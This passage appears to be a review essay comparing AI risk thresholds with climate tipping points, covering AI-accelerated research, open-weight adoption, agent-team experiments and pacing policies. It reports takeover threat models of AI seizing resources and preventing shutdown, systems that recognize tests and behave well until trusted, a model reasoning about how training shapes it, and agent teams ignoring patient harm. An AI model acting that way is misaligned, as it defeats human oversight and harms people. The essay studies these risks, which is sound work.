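The older view is that an AI system could become capable enough to take control by itself. Nick Bostrom, whose types of civilizational danger the previous section described, is one of its best-known proponents. The argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. A system much more capable than people, with a goal that conflicts with theirs, would therefore have reason to acquire computing power and prevent anyone from switching it off. More computing power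 would make it more capable, which would help it acquire even more of it.

In this view, the threshold lies in the capability of one system. A government could keep AI out of its hospitals, courts and power grids and still face danger from a system in a company's laboratory. Christiano partly agrees. He says that if AI improved fast enough, companies would have no time to deploy it widely, and the problems he describes would arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how fast capability grows compared with deployment.

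#### Slow adoption leaves time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings, production lines and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI methods, useful products, and changes in how organizations work. Even if methods advance quickly, organizational change depends on habits, laws and trust, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They recommend making society more resilient and keeping people in control of AI, and they are sceptical of drastic restrictions on the technology.

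This directly challenges Kulveit and colleagues, who think competition will force companies to adopt AI faster than regulators can respond. Both sides could be right about different industries. A delivery company can test an AI assistant on its customers next week, while a hospital that tested AI diagnoses on its patients that quickly would risk lawsuits and deaths.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while society deteriorates. The objection is strongest against Kasirzadeh's scenario, where the blackouts and financial crash would presumably also shut down data centres and cut off investment in new ones. Social damage could then slow AI down, which would be a stabilizing feedback. The objection is weaker against gradual disempowerment, because in that account the economy keeps growing and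 pays for further progress.

### Evidence from 2026

#### Feedback in AI research

AI now helps improve AI, the feedback that matters most for a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, speed up its research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose sharply between March and October.

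The last two columns of the table convert these shares into a rough speed-up. If agents complete a share s of the tasks without any human time, and the remaining tasks take people as long as before, researchers finish their work 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed in March | Completed in October | Speed-up in March | Speed-up in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
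| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

These speed-ups are illustrative. People spend time checking the agents' work, and experiments take computing time however quickly someone writes the code. But agents can also save time on tasks they don't finish, or run experiments nobody would otherwise have tried.

The formula also shows how steady progress could lead to rapid acceleration without a tipping point. As with chlorine and ozone, the effect grows faster than its cause. Raising the completed share from 46 to 56 per cent increases the speed-up from 1.9 to 2.3, but raising the share from 89 to 99 per cent increases the speed-up from 9 to 100.

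Tasks that agents do badly limit the speed-up. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company still considers people central to AI development.

The feedback is therefore real and growing, but success rates cannot show whether it sustains itself. It would do so only if each improvement sped up research enough for the next to arrive at least as soon, even as easy improvements run out. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory.

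This evidence supports the capability view more than the three accumulation accounts, because the feedback operates through a few laboratories. The evidence does little to show whether society as a whole is becoming dependent on AI.

#### The difficulty of reversing adoption

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee of the US House of Representatives investigated why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. The committees found that companies choose the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. These models are already widely used across the economy, but much of that use is hard to track because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

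The committees' chairmen compare this with telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), from the news site The Record, the chairmen warn that removing the models would take several years and billions in public money if they become established.

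But those figures come from the history of hardware. The chairmen say that replacing the models themselves can take "months of work". Months for each company could add up to years for a whole country, particularly if nobody knows where all the models are. Even so, this is much less severe than the permanent loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The chairmen also want Congress to support American alternatives, so they have a reason to stress the downsides of waiting.

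A company that replaces a Chinese model with an American one still depends on AI. To test whether that dependence is reversible, researchers would need to find out whether the company could give the work back to people, and how long that would take. This may depend on whether the company has kept any staff who know how to do the work.

Releasing a model for download is much harder to reverse than using one. Developers cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, so released models accumulate. The House Homeland Security Committee says users can remove a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. However, an old model gives an attacker less of an advantage once defenders have better ones.

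#### Teams of AI agents

Kasirzadeh's account depends on harms that appear when systems interact. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team. In one experiment, either a single agent or a team of nine had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same AI model.

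The instructions set two goals, which were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Teams using Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, which means they missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 35 or 36 points for the next two most capable models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so the gap does not consistently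 grow with capability.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in groups of people witnessing an emergency. Agents in a team mostly kept to their own part of the job. They were less likely to test the finished program, and more likely to ignore a harmful result they noticed, explain it away or treat it as another agent's problem.

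A shared group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Teams then did about as well as a single agent.

The experiment supports Kasirzadeh's claim that tests of individual systems can miss risks that come from their interaction. But the remedy worked as soon as the researchers applied it, so they found no sign of hysteresis. They also used only one team size for this task, and comparing one agent with nine cannot show whether the gap widens gradually or suddenly at a threshold.

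### Where the comparison with carbon dioxide breaks down

None of this evidence shows where a threshold lies. OpenAI's figures do not show how much research would have to be automated for progress to sustain itself, the House investigation did not establish how much use would be too much, and the sepsis experiment covered only teams of nine. Climate researchers also struggle to locate thresholds, but they have several advantages.

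Climate scientists know what to measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide has nearly the same effect on global temperature wherever people emit it, and instruments can measure its concentration in the atmosphere in parts per million. AI deployment has no such unit. One could count users, agents, spending, computing power or the share of decisions that AI makes, but a thousand copies of a model answering questions about parcels do not create the same risk as one copy controlling a power grid. A count can even fall while a risk rises. If ten companies replace ten different systems with one shared system, there are fewer systems but a greater risk of correlated failure.

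Climate researchers can also base their models on physical laws. Ice-sheet models give different thresholds for Greenland, but all of them have to account for the same heat, snowfall and melting ice. Kasirzadeh suggests computer simulations of how AI's social effects interact, but researchers would have to choose equations for trust, political influence or unemployment without established laws to guide them. Whether a threshold exists can depend on the strength of a single feedback, so the choice of equations might create or remove a threshold in the simulation, and nobody could check whether that choice was right.

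Ice cores and old shorelines show that ice sheets and ocean currents have changed greatly before. AI has no comparable record, because no society has yet handed most of its work to machines that can do nearly everything people do. Researchers therefore have to argue from other technologies, and their conclusions depend largely on which precedent they choose. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which people took decades to absorb. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete with them there too.

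Early-warning statistics are unlikely to help, because they apply to a system near a stable state, and AI use is changing too fast to have one. Kasirzadeh leaves open which signals might show that society was approaching a threshold.

#### Dependence instead of a lasting stock

Carbon dioxide stays in the air after people stop emitting it. The use of AI is itself closer to a flow, because a service stops when its operator switches it off. But the changes it causes could persist, such as lost skills, closed training programmes and laws written for an automated economy. Society's dependence on AI would therefore be a better analogue for accumulated carbon dioxide, measured by how much harm would follow if the systems failed or had to be shut down.

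People can also change how much dependence on AI is dangerous, whereas they can't change the temperature at which ice melts. A hospital that keeps paper records and trained staff can survive a failure that would paralyse another hospital with the same software. Better oversight, reserve capacity and safer AI systems could raise the threshold, while cost-cutting could lower it.

#### Systems that might wait

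Unlike an ice sheet, Christiano's influence-seeking AI systems could wait for an opportunity, because they would gain more by behaving well until people depended on them. Their good record would then encourage people to deploy more of them. He adds that if people became good at catching small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that alerted them to the larger danger.

A clean test record is weaker evidence that an AI system is safe if the system can recognize tests. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend. If a misaligned system would fail a fifth of all tests, ten clean tests reduce that probability to about 1 per cent. If it recognizes most tests and would fail only one in a hundred, ten clean tests reduce the probability only to 9 per cent. Years without visible change are also weak evidence that an ice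 sheet is stable, but only because ice responds slowly.

Limited evidence suggests that current models can do some of the reasoning this would require. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a pattern the two noticed at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might use its answers for training and that its present actions could make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had asked it to consider this, and the tests did not mention training.

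A model trying to keep a bad goal would need such reasoning to behave well during training and pursue the goal afterwards. But GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of the model's attempts during training to work out what would earn a high score. They saw it only occasionally and in one model, and thinking about training is still far from waiting years for a chance to seize control. The finding makes one step of Christiano's account more plausible, but the other steps remain untested.

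### Limits on amount, level and pace

Governments would want to limit deployment if AI is dangerous mainly because of how much people depend on it. They would want to limit capability if one system could cross a dangerous threshold, and the pace if society cannot keep up.

#### Amount

A cap on total deployment would resemble a carbon budget, but without a common unit nobody could say how much remained. Kasirzadeh proposes something less ambitious, a network of agencies that monitor AI in their own sectors and share information, as financial regulators do to spot risks to the whole banking system. A regulator could then set local limits, such as requiring a power company to show that it can operate for a month without its AI systems, or forbidding the hospitals in a region from all relying on the same model.

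Such rules would address correlated failure directly and would be useful even if no threshold existed. But they would cost money, which would give companies in countries without them an advantage. They would also do nothing about a dangerous system its developer had not yet released.

#### Level

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the early development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. Because the countries do not trust one another, much of the proposal is about verification.

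A limit of this kind suits the capability view. It is also easier to inspect, because training large models requires many specialized chips, which inspectors can count more easily than uses of AI. However, dependence on AI could keep growing below the limit. If today's models are already good enough to replace a large share of workers, the agreement would not affect most of the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

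The limit is also difficult to set. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants governments to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) agrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that governments should have this power, but says using it would involve disputed judgements because the science of assessing such risks is still immature. The group prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow progress without anyone having to decide exactly which capability is dangerous.

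#### Pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits. His main proposal for slowing the feedback in AI research is to make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

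It has also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its stored values. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

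The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how long each measure would delay two future systems: one that could fully automate AI research and one that could do nearly all office work.

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

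The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues, so it still makes much of the same progress. A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the feedback every time a better model appears. These estimates are very uncertain, and the one for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

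Amodei's figure of six weeks is roughly how far the delay could set Anthropic back in its race with other companies, while the forecasters' figure of 2 to 3 days is the extra time it might give everyone else. Anthropic could still use the six weeks to make the next model safer, a benefit that a forecast of capabilities does not include.

The two sides also disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks this would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project had already proposed in July that countries delay superintelligence until 2040.

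#### What a slower pace would achieve

A slower pace only postpones crossing a threshold that is a fixed level, but slowing down enough can prevent crossing one that is a rate, as in rate-induced tipping.

Suppose that dependence on AI grows by a fixed number of units a year. In the first case, people lose control when the total reaches 60 units. In the second, the total does not matter, but people lose control if dependence gets 30 units ahead of their ability to manage it. Institutions learn, and the further behind they are, the faster they catch up:

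yearly change in the gap = pace − 0.25 × gap

The gap stops growing when it reaches four times the pace, so it can reach 30 units only if the pace is above 7.5.

| Pace (units a year) | Years until the total reaches 60 | Years until the gap reaches 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 11 |
| 7 | 8.6 | Never |

The units are invented, but the pattern would hold for any similar system. Halving the pace from 20 to 10 delays crossing the threshold by about three or four years, whether the threshold is a level or a rate. Cutting the pace from 8 to 7 delays the crossing by about one more year if the threshold is a level, and prevents the crossing permanently if it is a rate. The benefit of a small slowdown therefore depends on how close the pace already is to the critical rate, which nobody knows.

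The capability view implies that the risk depends on the level of capability AI reaches. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about the rate of change, since they expect institutions to adapt if change takes decades. The three accumulation accounts involve both level and rate. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, automation comes too quickly for workers to retrain. Christiano's point of no recovery is a level of dependence, which a society could also reach slowly. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, slower adoption would give regulators time to catch up, but competition would continue to push people out of the economy unless governments used that time to change the incentives.

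Extra time is much more useful if people can raise the threshold while they wait. Suppose that safety research raises the 60-unit level by 4 units a year. At a pace of 10 units a year, the crossing comes after 10 years instead of 6. At a pace of 5, it comes after 60 years instead of 12, and at 4 or less it never comes. Whether and when the crossing comes depends on the difference between the two rates. Slowing AI helps only if safety research does not slow by the same proportion, which is a concern because researchers use the newest models both as test subjects and as assistants.

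A single pause helps much less than a lasting slowdown. If the total matters and dependence stops growing for six weeks, the crossing comes six weeks later. If the gap matters instead, a six-week pause when the gap is 20 units and the pace is 10 delays the crossing by about 12 weeks, because institutions catch up a little while dependence stands still. The gap then grows again and still reaches the threshold of 30. At a steady pace of 7, it would stop at 28.
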